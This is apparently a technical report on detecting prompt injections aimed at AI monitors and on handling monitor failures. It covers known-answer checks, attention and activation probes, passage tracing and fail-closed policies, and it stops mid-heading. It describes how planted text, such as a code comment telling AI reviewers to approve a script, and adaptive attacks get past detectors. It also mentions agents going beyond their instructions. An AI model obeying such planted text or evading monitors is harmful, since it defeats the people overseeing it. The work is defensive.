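*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples with the key DGDSGNH. The clean text is one sentence from a film review. The model replies "DGDSGNH", so the text passes. The contaminated text adds an instruction to classify another review as positive or negative. The model replies "negative" without the key, so the operator flags the text. The reply also helps explain what happened, because the operator never asked about sentiment, so the request must have come from the text.

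The check depends on a model that is easy to distract. Liu and colleagues also tried it with two models that other researchers had trained to resist planted instructions. Neither raised a false alarm, but they missed 99% and 95% of attacks adapted to the check. About one in twenty of the missed texts still made the model follow the planted instruction while doing its real job of detecting hate speech. An operator with a resistant monitor therefore needs a second, more easily distracted model for the check. If the key is missing from the second model's output, the text may have distracted that model, but this doesn't show that it distracted the monitor.

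Some models are unsuitable for other reasons. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) tested the plain check with five small models. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent text. Random guessing would give 0.5. On one collection of short texts, four of the models scored between 0.89 and 0.99, but Gemma 2 scored 0.27, which means the key was missing more often for innocent texts than for attacks.

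### Training a model to lose the key

DataSentinel is a known-answer check with a model that Liu and colleagues trained to be distractible. They started with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and repeated two steps three times. First, a program simulated an attacker by searching for text that would make an application's model follow a planted instruction while the detecting model still returned the key. The researchers then adjusted the detecting model so that it would lose the key on those texts but return it on clean ones. In the second step they minimised:

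β × (average key loss on clean texts) − (average key loss on contaminated texts)

The key loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model writes the key. β sets the balance between avoiding false alarms and catching attacks, and the researchers set it to 1. If a model writes the key with 90% probability on both clean and contaminated texts, the two losses cancel out and the total is 0. If the probabilities are 99% on clean texts and 1% on contaminated ones, the losses are 0.01 and 4.6, and the total falls to about −4.6.

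Training took about three hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $0.90. A check took 1.6 seconds, while the application's model took 15.3 seconds to do its own work.

The researchers tested both checks on seven standard datasets of possibly duplicate sentence pairs, sentences with grammar mistakes, hate speech, logical inferences, film reviews, text-message spam and news summaries. They took 100 clean texts from each and made 35,700 contaminated ones. The plain check, run with the same model before training, flagged 1% to 10% of the clean texts, depending on the dataset. Under one of the strongest attacks, it missed up to 21% of the contaminated texts, depending on the planted task. DataSentinel flagged one of the 700 clean texts and missed at most 7% of the contaminated ones in any combination of attack and task. With a sample of that size, its true false alarm rate could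 still be about 0.7%.

Liu and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew everything about the detector except the key. In the strongest of these attacks, the planted task was always to classify sentiment. On six of the datasets, the plain check missed 18% to 53% of the attacks, while DataSentinel missed at most 6%. On the film reviews, where the application's real task was also to classify sentiment, DataSentinel missed 87%. The researchers explain that when the two tasks match, an attacker doesn't need to plant an instruction because misleading material is enough.

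This exception matters for monitors because an attacker usually wants a particular answer to the monitor's own question and doesn't need to give it a different task. The framing texts that Zhou and colleagues added to harmful replies reversed safety verdicts without containing a command, so a known-answer check might well have missed them.

### Later tests of DataSentinel

Other researchers tested DataSentinel on messier material. *AlignSentinel* (2026) covers eight areas of use, including coding, and *WAInjectBench* (2025) covers text that AI agents encounter on the web.

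| Test | False alarms on clean text | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original datasets, existing attacks | 0–1% | 0–7% |
| Original datasets, strongest adapted attack | 0–1% | 0–6% on six datasets, 87% on the seventh |
| *AlignSentinel*, instructions planted in outside content | 0–48% | 0–31% |
| *WAInjectBench*, web text | Few | 82% on average |

The average for web text conceals large differences. DataSentinel caught 98% of one type of attack and none of several others.

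Long inputs are a more serious problem for anyone who monitors files or agent transcripts. Several of DataSentinel's developers also worked on *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research papers, CVs, code reviews and email threads that run to thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. The plain check flagged 100% of the clean documents, so its flags were no evidence of manipulation. DataSentinel flagged between 54% and 100% of them.

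*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) found that content written to anticipate a known-answer check can pass it. DataSentinel is one such check.

### A missing key compared with a parse error

Repeating seven characters is much easier than writing valid JSON, so there are fewer innocent reasons to fail. On the original short texts, DataSentinel caught nearly every attack and had a false alarm rate of about 0.14%. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 700, compared with 20 for the hypothetical monitor's parse errors in the previous section.

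That advantage depends on the content. In the *AlignSentinel* application areas where DataSentinel raised false alarms, the ratio ranged from about 2 to about 90. On the long documents in *LongPIBench*, it would have been at most 1.9 even if DataSentinel had caught every attack. An operator who scans long files could therefore learn more from an unexpected parse error than from a missing key.

A missing key can also have an innocent cause. The content may include legitimate instructions, such as a guide to installing a program, or the model may misspell the key. (*DataSentinel* prints the key as both DGDSGHN and DGDSGNH, and a model that made the same mistake would fail the check.) If the model refuses or times out during the check, the operator should record that the check itself failed, not that the key was missing, since the cause may have nothing to do with planted instructions.

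The operator should keep the monitor's whole reply, because its details can help explain what went wrong. A misspelled key suggests an accident. If the monitor answers a question that appears only in the content it was reviewing, that is strong evidence that the content contains an instruction. An ordinary parse error rarely gives such a specific clue. Someone still has to read the instruction to find out whether its author meant it for a model or for people.

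A returned key is weak evidence that no attack occurred. If the check misses 82% of attacks and raises almost no false alarms, a pass lowers the odds of an attack by only about a fifth.

### Improbable text

Another simple check is to measure how surprising the content is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

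perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ... + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

If each token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Attack text generated by automated search often has much higher perplexity because it is partly gibberish. The examples in *DataSentinel* mix stray punctuation, fragments of code and unrelated words.

Perplexity is much less useful against an attack in fluent prose, because such text isn't improbable. In *LongPIBench*, the most successful handwritten attack was an ordinary English message that claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a senior engineer. With Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded in 87% of code reviews, while the other handwritten attacks succeeded in about a third.

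Innocent files can also have high perplexity, especially compressed code, encoded images and text in languages the model handles poorly, so the operator should establish a normal range for each type of file. Very low values deserve attention too. The package ESET described repeats one phrase tens of thousands of times, so its text would become highly predictable after the first few repetitions.

### Shifts in attention

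An operator who runs an open model can also look inside it. When a language model is about to write a token, each of its attention heads divides its attention among the earlier tokens, in shares that add up to 100%. Hung and colleagues found that some heads normally give a large share to the operator's instruction, but shift it to the planted instruction during an attack. Their detector, Attention Tracker, averages the shares that n of these heads give to the operator's instruction just before the model starts its answer:

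focus score = (a₁ + a₂ + ... + aₙ) ÷ n

If three heads give the instruction 60%, 50% and 40% of their attention, the focus score is 0.5. If an attack reduces the shares to 20%, 15% and 10%, the score falls to 0.15. The operator flags any text whose score is below a chosen threshold.

The researchers needed only 30 machine-written sentences to establish what was normal. They compared these with the same sentences plus a simple planted instruction, and kept the attention heads that clearly separated the two sets, about 0.3% of all heads in Llama 3 8B. On two collections of short texts, the detector's AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00. AUROC combines results across all thresholds, so it does not show how many attacks the detector would catch at a 1% false alarm rate. Both collections were also older than the detector, so the attackers could not have adapted to it.

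Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, repeated the test in October 2026 and confirmed the result on short texts, with an average AUROC of 0.97. On tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents that handle things like banking and messages, the average was 0.57, barely better than chance. They had only 51 AgentDojo samples, but *LongPIBench* also found a problem with long inputs, where Attention Tracker flagged 23% to 43% of clean documents.

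The agent tasks contained long, structured tool outputs, and attention did not always shift in the expected direction. In one model, Kawasaki and Lee found that about 42% of heads paid more attention to the user's instruction during an attack. Attention Tracker ignores such heads, while Kawasaki and Lee's version gives every head a positive or negative weight. Their version scored 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on other examples from the same benchmark, but only 0.62 to 0.65 after training on different data. Operators who want to use attention as a signal therefore need examples from their own service.

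### Changes in internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a detector called TaskTracker, which records them twice, once after the model has read the user's instruction and again after it has also read the outside text. The detector uses the difference:

change = activations after instruction and text − activations after instruction alone

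The researchers trained a simple classifier on the changes caused by clean paragraphs and by paragraphs with a planted instruction. For each of six models, the best version of the classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on new kinds of attack. The AUROC was 0.934 on a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, code and several languages. Retraining raised it to 0.989.

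TaskTracker also withstood two handwritten attempts to disguise the planted instruction. This was only a mild test, and Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that later attacks may succeed. They also say it is unclear what the activations capture.

One experiment with TaskTracker shows how much the operator's prompt can affect the result. The model's task was to summarise harmless chat logs full of instructions. A version of TaskTracker that measures the change as a distance gave these logs an average of 1.15, between the averages for clean text (0.55) and attacks (1.57). When the prompt included a strong instruction to ignore any instructions in the logs, the average fell to 0.54. An operator who changes the monitor's prompt therefore has to measure the normal range again.

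A high AUROC can also come from a shortcut in the test. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examined probes on six open models. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Researchers usually test them by comparing the moment when an agent has just read planted text with other moments in the same conversation. But in AgentDojo, the planted text appears at predictable points and makes the tool's output longer. A formula that used only position and length had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

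Kale and Vishwanath then made fairer comparisons by pairing each attack with two harmless versions. One was the same moment in a run of the same task without the planted text. The other replaced the planted instruction with a harmless notice in the same formatting. At the default threshold, in the applications used for training, probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the clean versions and 98% of the harmless notices across the six models. Adding similar cases to the training data and using a different classifier lowered these medians to 17% and 11%.

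Kale and Vishwanath also tested a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs. The improved probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and flagged about 2% of the harmless notices, while the usual kind caught 79% and flagged 22%. In applications that were new to it, the improved probe caught 82% of the successful attacks. Of the tests of internal signals described here, this one best indicates how a detector would perform in real use, because it measures detection at a low false alarm rate and includes difficult innocent cases. However, it did not include attackers who adapted to the probe.

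Earlier work suggests that such attackers would do better. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that adapted inputs got past both activation probes and detectors for unusual activations.

### Distance from trusted behaviour

Attention Tracker and TaskTracker both need examples of attacks, but mechanistic anomaly detection needs only trusted examples. The operator flags an input if the model's internal activity on it is too far from its activity on those examples. The trusted content that an operator collects to measure ordinary failures could also be used here.

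Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many ways to measure that distance. One was the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the list of activations for a new item, μ is the average for the trusted items, and Σ describes how much the trusted activations vary and which of them vary together. For a single activation, the formula gives the distance from the average in standard deviations. If an activation averages 10 across the trusted items with a standard deviation of 2, a new item with a value of 16 has a distance of 3.

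The researchers trained two models to answer correctly when a question contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They gave the detectors easy questions with the first set of names as trusted examples. The detectors then had to recognise when a model was using the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

The best method had an average AUROC of 0.94 for Mistral 7B and 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, but it had access to unlabelled examples from the test. No method worked for every model and task, and for Llama many results outside arithmetic were close to chance. AUROC also doesn't show how well the methods would work at a low false alarm rate. The researchers built the odd behaviour into the models, so the methods weren't tested against an attacker trying to escape detection.

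In a monitor, this method would also flag harmless content that is merely new, such as the first Greek invoice. But it could reveal a kind of manipulation that nobody has examples of yet.

### Disagreement between monitors

Adapting an attack to evade one detector may have little effect on how often another detector catches it. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) compares an activation probe in a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a separate text classifier, each set to flag 5% of innocent texts. The probe caught 100% of ordinary injections and the classifier caught 62.5%. When the researchers adapted the attack to evade the probe, the probe's detection rate fell to 47.5%, while the classifier's fell only to 60%.

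The table shows how informative the two results would be together if their errors were independent.

| Result | Adapted attacks | Innocent texts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the text | 28.5% | 0.25% | 114 |
| Only one flags it | 50.5% | 9.5% | 5.3 |
| Neither flags it | 21% | 90.25% | 0.23 |

In this example, disagreement is a reason to look more closely, but it is much weaker evidence than two alarms. Its main benefit is that the operator would notice 79% of the adapted attacks, compared with 47.5% using the probe alone. However, nearly 10% of innocent texts would also need attention. In practice, the detectors' errors are unlikely to be independent, because an article that quotes an attack could easily set off both. That would make the ratio for two alarms lower than 114.

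Monitors also disagree for ordinary reasons, as the judges in *RefusalBench* did. Even one model can give different results by different routes, as Cohen found with Gemini. The operator needs to know how often two monitors disagree on trusted content before treating a disagreement as suspicious. It helps to choose monitors that work differently, such as a language model and a program that searches for known patterns.

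Using several detectors together will not stop a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past such combinations, although the detectors could still block some unsophisticated attempts.

### A score that contradicts its reason

An operator can also check whether the monitor's written reason matches its score. They can give the reason, without the score or the original content, to a person or a second model, ask for a new score, and compare the gap between the two scores with the usual gap on trusted content. If the monitor gave a file a suspicion score of 1 and the second reader gives the monitor's reason an 8, someone should open the file. A second model should not be the only safeguard, because the reason may quote the planted text, which could manipulate the second model too.

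Checking whether a monitor's score matches its stated reason would catch some manipulation that leaves the format intact. In the test by Li, Xiong and colleagues, for example, most of Gemini 3 Flash's inflated scores came with at least as many listed weaknesses as before. The check would not help if the planted text had softened the reason as well as the score.

A contradiction is stronger evidence of a wrong verdict than of manipulation, because a monitor can also misread an honest remark as permission, as Anthropic's auto-mode monitor did.

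## Finding out why the monitor failed

An operator can usually narrow down why a monitor failed in seven steps: check the logs, read the raw output, rerun the item, force the output format, try another model family, isolate the passage responsible, and examine it. The early steps mostly reveal technical accidents, while the last two are the most likely to show whether somebody planted text.

### From the logs to a second model

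A timeout or server error in the service logs suggests an accident, although a very long file can also cause a timeout. The logs can also show why an answer was truncated. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output on batch-api giving incomplete results*, a developer found that a content filter, not a length limit, had cut off the JSON. An empty answer may be the fault of the operator's own code. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes returns nothing, with a stop code that indicates a normal ending, when a program adds text immediately after a tool's results. Sending the same request again does not help.

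The operator can read the raw output only if the monitor's software saved it. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, keeps the text of every malformed answer and never converts it to the nearest valid label. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) sorts unreadable scores into numbers written as words, numbers outside the scale, ranges, and answers that ended too early. Each type was about as common on inputs altered to study bias as on the originals, so the type of error was little help in telling whether somebody had changed the text. An answer to a question the operator never asked is much stronger evidence of a planted instruction than any of these errors.

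The operator then runs the same item several more times without changing anything. If the failure disappears, a temporary fault is likely, though planted text may also cause failures only some of the time. If the item fails every time, the cause is probably the content, the prompt or a fixed limit. Running similar trusted files through the monitor helps to tell these last three causes apart.

Forcing the output format shows whether the model could judge the file but failed to format its verdict. If the model refuses instead, formatting was not the problem. OpenAI's service marks refusals so that a program can detect them, but enforcing a strict format on an open model can hide them.

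When a monitor fails, one from another model family may succeed for reasons unrelated to manipulation. Model families divide text into tokens differently, and *AgentTrace* (2026), a paper on identifying the model behind an agent, found that the more two families' token boundaries differed, the more their parser failures did too (a correlation of 0.54). Its inputs were designed to bring out such differences, so they should be smaller on ordinary files. Anthropic also notes that when one Claude model refuses a request, another can usually answer it. A second model's success is therefore weak evidence about why the first failed, but its answer may describe the passage that stopped the first model.

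### Why a later "allow" does not cancel a failure

Researchers often repeat a call until they get a readable answer. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of AI judges, retried malformed replies up to five times with increasingly strict instructions. Retrying is reasonable when nobody is attacking the judge, but in a monitor it discards what may be the only visible sign of manipulation and gives the attacker another chance.

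Suppose a manipulated file makes a monitor fail in 60% of runs, return "block" in 30% and return "allow" in 10%. If the runs are independent, the operator's rule for handling failures determines how often the file gets through.

| Rule | Chance that the file gets through |
|---|---|
| Run once and block the file if the monitor fails | 10% |
| Repeat until there is a valid verdict | 25% |
| Run up to ten times and stop at the first "allow" | 65% |
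| Run five times and require five "allow" verdicts | 0.001% |

The operator should therefore keep every result and act on the most suspicious one. A "block" outranks a failure, and a failure outranks an "allow" unless the operator has found and fixed an innocent cause. An "allow" obtained by forcing the format or shortening the file helps diagnose the failure, but it is not a verdict on the original file.

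This rule causes more false alarms. If an innocent file has a 1% chance of a "block" in each run, it has a 4.9% chance of getting at least one "block" in five runs. The operator should also link the results to the file, so that an uploader cannot erase a failure by submitting the file again.

### Locating the responsible passage

The most direct test is to remove a passage and see whether the failure stops. *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence for AI agents, measures a passage's effect on an output as:

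Δ = ln P(output given everything) − ln P(output given everything except the passage)

If a monitor refuses a file with 80% probability and removing one paragraph lowers this to 2%, Δ is 3.7. Removing an irrelevant paragraph might lower it to 76%, which gives a Δ of 0.05. An operator who cannot see the model's probabilities can estimate them from repeated runs. Replacing the paragraph with neutral text of the same length is better than deleting it, because shortening the file may prevent a truncation or timeout regardless of the paragraph's content.

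This test works badly if the file contains several copies of the planted text, since removing one leaves the others. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) planted an instruction five times in texts averaging 10,000 to 18,000 words. When they removed one piece of text at a time, only 17% to 21% of the pieces that seemed most responsible contained planted text. When they gave the model each piece alone, the figure was 94% to 98%. An operator can try both methods, because testing pieces alone can miss text that works only in combination with other pieces.

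AttnTrace uses the model's attention. It randomly selects pieces of the text 30 times and measures how much attention the output gives to the most important words in each piece. Each selection contains fewer competing copies of the planted text, so the influence of any one copy is easier to see. AttnTrace returned five pieces per text, and 96% to 99% of them contained planted text. These made up 78% to 85% of all the pieces with planted text, close to the most that five could cover.

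In two further tests, planted texts made a model reply with something like "I don't know". AttnTrace found all the planted texts, and removing what it found stopped these replies. If the monitor is a closed model, an operator can trace with an open model instead. But attention cannot explain a refusal by a separate safety filter, so the operator then has to remove or isolate passages to find the cause.

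*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for the planted instruction directly. It splits the text into fragments where the meaning shifts and tests them with a version of the detector DataSentinel retrained on fragments. The retrained detector still missed 63% of planted fragments when it examined each one alone, because part of an instruction may not look like an instruction. PromptLocate therefore looks for the shortest opening stretch of the text that the detector flags. It tests the first half, then the first quarter or three quarters depending on the result, and so on, which takes about six tests for 64 fragments. It then removes the last fragment of that stretch and repeats the search until the detector flags nothing. A separate step looks for planted material that contains no instruction.

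On short texts, at least 95% of the words PromptLocate selected were planted, and it found at least 95% of the planted words. In four groups of AgentDojo tasks, the same two figures were 86% to 98% and 73% to 96%. *SpanGuard* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favourable results. PromptLocate reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent from 30.8% to 11.9%. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 73.7% to 52.6%, presumably because it removed innocent text the agent needed.

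Locating a passage doesn't prove that somebody planted it. Jia and colleagues designed PromptLocate for texts already identified as contaminated, and AttnTrace would return five pieces of text even from a file nobody had tampered with.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, trained AttnLocate, a detector that marks the passages responsible for an agent's action or reports that there are none. It caught 93.4% of the cases in which unauthorised text had guided the action and raised a false alarm in 6.7% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 14. The passages it marked overlapped the true ones by 74% on average. On inputs longer than 2,048 tokens, it caught 85.7%, but false alarms fell to 1.6%, so an alarm was stronger evidence. The detector needs access to the model's attention, and the researchers tested it on agents' actions, not on monitors' refusals.

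Another approach is to translate a model's internal states into words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that these descriptions explicitly named an attack at only 5 to 181 of about 110,000 positions per model, but 80% to 100% of those positions were inside the planted text. A description that names an attack would therefore be strong evidence of a planted instruction, but the lack of one would be little evidence against it.

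### Who wrote it?

Once the operator has a passage, they should first check it with ordinary programs, because these cannot follow its instructions. Such programs can find invisible characters, decode disguised text and search for the same wording elsewhere. A person then reads the passage in context.

Wang, Ma and colleagues divide the judgement into two questions: whether the passage gives an AI an instruction, and whether the user's task authorises it. In one test, asking them separately reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.3% to 0.8%. In another, telling the judge where the passage came from reduced that share from 3.65% to 0.32%. The operator should take the source from its own records, since a web page can contain text that imitates a system message. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) applies the same idea to text planted to make an agent refuse legitimate work,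 and has the agent verify warnings before refusing.

Where a passage first appears in an agent's transcript is evidence of who wrote it. If it first appears in a web page or file that the agent opened, the likely author is whoever wrote that source. If it first appears in the agent's output, and nothing the agent read contains it, the agent probably wrote it. *DriftNet* (2026), a detector for agent transcripts, identified exactly where the planted text entered in 98.7% of 775 attacked transcripts, but an operator still has to check who controlled that source.

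The user may also have typed the passage, or uploaded it without knowing it was there, as a recruiter might with an applicant's CV. If the operator knows which account each part of the content came from, it can trace the passage to an account. For each of 30 products, Jia and colleagues split a planted instruction among three of the ten reviews. When their retrained detector checked each review separately, it flagged 44% of the innocent reviews and missed 32% of the planted ones. Searching groups of reviews lowered these rates to 1% and 2%.

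The passage may also be an example in a harmless document about prompt injection. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge model the parts of the text that most influenced an agent's action, along with written rules about what counts as an injection. One rule exempts harmless instructions that the user's task requires. An operator could add a rule for quoted examples, but should check that the instruction is part of an example, because an attacker could hide a working instruction in an article about attacks.

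### A long Greek contract

The following three cases are invented. In the first, a customer uploads a 60-page contract in Greek, and the monitor's answer stops before the score. The operator checks the log and finds that the answer reached its 200-token limit. The raw output is a sensible summary in Greek, and five more runs also reach the limit. After confirming that the monitor received all 60 pages, the operator raises the limit to 1,000 tokens. Five new runs each return a suspicion score of 1 out of 10 with an accurate reason.

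At the old limit, the monitor also fails on seven of ten Greek contracts written by the company's own lawyers. Some models have much more trouble with Greek. In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable score for 47% of Greek texts, compared with 4% of English ones, when it rated them individually. Katzy and colleagues found that Qwen3 VL 235B often failed in Greek when it had to reason first.

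A search in Greek and English finds no text addressed to AI readers. The operator concludes that the limit was too low and raises it for all Greek files. The new score can replace the truncated answers because the operator has fixed the cause and none of those answers described anything suspicious.

### A biology paper

A user uploads a paper about bird flu, and the monitor returns no text, only a refusal code with a biology category. It refuses five more times, and forcing the output format doesn't change the result. A model from another provider gives the paper a low suspicion score and describes it as ordinary virology.

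The operator divides the paper into twelve sections and submits each separately. The monitor refuses only the methods section. A Nikkei investigation cited by Wang, Geng and colleagues found concealed instructions to AI reviewers in papers from 14 universities, so hidden text is a realistic concern. But a program finds no invisible text in this paper, and the file matches the publisher's copy.

The monitor also refuses two similar papers from a trusted library. A biologist reads the methods section and finds that it belongs in the paper and contains nothing unusual for the field. A filter reacting to the sensitive subject probably caused the refusals. The main reason to think the paper is harmless is the biologist's reading, rather than the second model's low score.

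### A file with a message to AI readers

A coding agent proposes to add an installation script to a project. The monitor outputs a sentence saying that the script has passed review, but gives no score. The log shows that the response ended normally. In five more runs, it produces three similar sentences, one "allow" and one "block". When its output format is forced, the monitor returns a score of 1. A model from another family returns "block" and mentions a comment addressed to automated reviewers.

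The operator splits the script into 20 pieces and tests each one. Only the piece containing the comment produces the sentence about passing review. After the operator replaces the comment with neutral text of the same length, all ten runs return a valid verdict. Even if the original script caused a failure only 30% of the time, ten valid verdicts in a row would happen by chance less than 3% of the time.

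The comment is an instruction to AI reviewers to report the script as approved. It is not a quoted example, and it has no function in the script. The operator finds the same words on a web page that the agent had opened earlier, in a code sample that the user had asked the agent to adapt. The page's author probably wrote the comment for AI reviewers in general, and nothing suggests that the agent copied it to deceive this monitor. The two "block" verdicts take precedence over the "allow" verdict and the forced score of 1.

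### What each test suggests

The table gives the most typical results, but exceptions are common.

| Test | Technical accident | Difficult or sensitive innocent content | Deliberate targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service log | Server error or a limit set too low | Length limit, or a refusal that matches the subject | Any code, including a normal ending |
| Raw output | Broken JSON, repetition or nothing | Refusal or truncated answer about the real subject | Response to an instruction the operator did not give |
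| Same item again | Failure often disappears | Failure usually returns | Failure returns, or verdicts vary |
| Forced format | Sensible verdict | Refusal or truncation remains | Refusal, or a confident wrong verdict |
| Another model family | Usually works | Works, or fails on the same subject | Fails, obeys the text or reports it |
| Similar trusted files | Fail too if the fault is in the system | Often fail too | Rarely fail |
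| Removing or isolating passages | No single passage responsible | Responsible passage belongs in the document | Responsible passage is out of place |
| Reading and tracing the passage | Nothing unusual | Ordinary material or a quoted example | Instruction or decoy with no other apparent purpose |

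## What to do with the content while the cause is unknown

Finding out why a monitor failed can take seconds or days, and the operator has to decide what to do with the content in the meantime. They can let it through, block it, hold it for human review, or pass it to another check. They can also log it as suspicious, but logging alone does not stop it. If the monitor guards against serious harm, the default should usually be to keep the content out until something else has checked it, whether or not anyone attacked the monitor.

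### Fail-safe defaults

Failing closed applies a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which advised designers to refuse access unless there is a reason to permit it. They called the principle fail-safe defaults and credited it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. In a service that follows it, an "allow" from the monitor is the reason to let a file through. If the monitor fails, that reason is missing, so the file stays out without anyone having to decide whether it is an attack.

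Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that a mistake in a design that denies access by default tends to refuse people who should have access, which somebody soon notices. A mistake in a design that allows access by default tends to let in people who shouldn't have it, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose an update to a parser leaves it unable to read any verdict. If the service fails closed, customers will complain within hours that their uploads are stuck. If it fails open, uploads will go through unchecked and the service will seem to be working normally.

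Blocking is not always the safe choice, though. Saltzer and Schroeder counted "unauthorized denial of use", in which an intruder stops others from using a system, as a security violation. They also described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

Some designers had proposed systems that reliably record a breach instead of preventing it, which can work if the owner can limit the damage afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder were doubtful, noting that computer systems rarely used this approach because it is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover the breach. Letting content through with a log entry has the same weakness. It may be adequate for a comment that a moderator can delete later, but not for a command that deletes a database.

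### What deployed products do

*Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, an independent analysis of the code behind Anthropic's auto mode, describes a monitor that fails closed. If the parser can't read the first stage's answer, the action goes to the second stage, and if it can't read that answer either, the program blocks the action.

Anthropic's documentation confirms the block, but not the detail about the first stage. The *Error reference* says that after an unreadable reply, users see a message that auto mode is "blocking it for safety". A later version of Anthropic's guide, from November 2026, covers more kinds of failure.

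| What goes wrong with the check | What happens to the action |
|---|---|
| The reply is unreadable | Blocked, though a retry usually succeeds |
| The model is overloaded or does not answer in time | Blocked, and the agent usually retries |
| A separate safety filter refuses the monitor's request | Blocked, and retrying does not help |
| The conversation is too long, even after any attempt to shorten it | The user decides, or the action does not run if there is no way to ask |
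| Ten responses in a row bring no verdict from a check on Anthropic's servers | Blocked, and the agent stops working |

When the monitor fails in one of these ways, Claude Code's auto mode blocks some actions and holds others for a person to review, but it never counts the failure as approval. The advice to retry is convenient, but a retry gives planted text another chance to get an "allow". This risk is smaller when Claude Code sends the request itself, because the monitor then doesn't receive web pages or other tool output. The same policy would be riskier for a file scanner.

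Failing closed also does not help when the monitor gives a wrong verdict. In Anthropic's test of auto mode on 10,000 real actions by its employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for that last group could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic does not report separately how often the monitor gave no verdict.

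A wrong block does little harm in this setting, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar monitor for actions that would take it outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the monitor's use at OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review and 7 were denied. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

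Other products fail open. LiteLLM, software that passes requests between applications and language models, can have a judge model score each response from 0 to 100. According to LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, if the call to the judge fails or the verdict is unreadable, the software logs a warning and returns the response anyway. The "on_failure" setting defaults to "block", but it applies only when the judge returns a readable score that is too low. An operator could easily assume from the setting's name that the check fails closed. Failing open is reasonable in the documentation's main example, where the judge scores helpfulness and tone, but it would be a poor choice for a malware check.

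### Weighing harm against delay

The choice between holding an item and letting it through depends on what a mistake would cost. The operator should hold the item if:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the item would do harm if it got through, L is the loss from that harm, and C is the loss from holding the item, including the reviewer's time and the delay to the user.

Suppose a monitor fails on 1,000 items in a day, and 5 of them are harmful, so p is 0.5%. Each harmful item would cause a loss of $20,000. Review takes five minutes and costs $5, and the delay costs another $3, so C is $8. The expected loss from letting an item through is $100, which is more than C, so the operator should hold it. Holding is worthwhile whenever p is above $8 ÷ $20,000, or 0.04%, so the operator should hold an item even when they are 99.9% sure it is harmless.

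In this rule, p is the chance that the content is harmful, whether or not anyone targeted the monitor, so ordinary malware counts. An operator who does not know p can start with the share of harmful items among all the content the service receives, and correct it as reviewers check the failed items. To be confident that p is below 1 in 2,500, the operator would need about 7,500 failed items to be reviewed without a harmful one being found, by the rule of three.

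The table compares the choices for the same 1,000 items, with a second column for a service where each harmful item causes a loss of only $2,000. It uses an assumed cost of $40 in lost business for each harmless item that is permanently blocked. A reviewer catches four of the five harmful items and releases all the harmless ones. The second check costs 10 cents an item. It flags four of the harmful items and 20 harmless ones, which then go to a reviewer.

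| Choice | Total cost if L is $20,000 | Total cost if L is $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Block everything permanently | $39,800 | $39,800 |
| Hold everything for a person | $28,000 | $10,000 |
| Second check, then a person if it flags the item | about $36,300 | about $3,900 |

Human review is cheapest when the possible loss is large, and the second check is cheapest when it is smaller. In the right-hand column, holding everything costs the same as letting everything through, even though p × L is $10 and C is only $8. The reviewer misses one harmful item in five, so review prevents only $8 of the expected $10 loss. A more exact rule multiplies the left side by r, the share of harmful items that the reviewer catches:

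p × L × r > C

The second check should work differently from the first. When a monitor refuses to analyze a file, Cohen recommends sending it to static analysis (which examines code without running it), an isolated computer where the program can run safely, or a person.

The rule is least reliable when the possible loss is enormous and nobody can estimate its probability. A fixed policy is safer in those cases. For example, it could forbid agents from deleting production data without a valid verdict or a person's approval.

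### When the whole monitor fails

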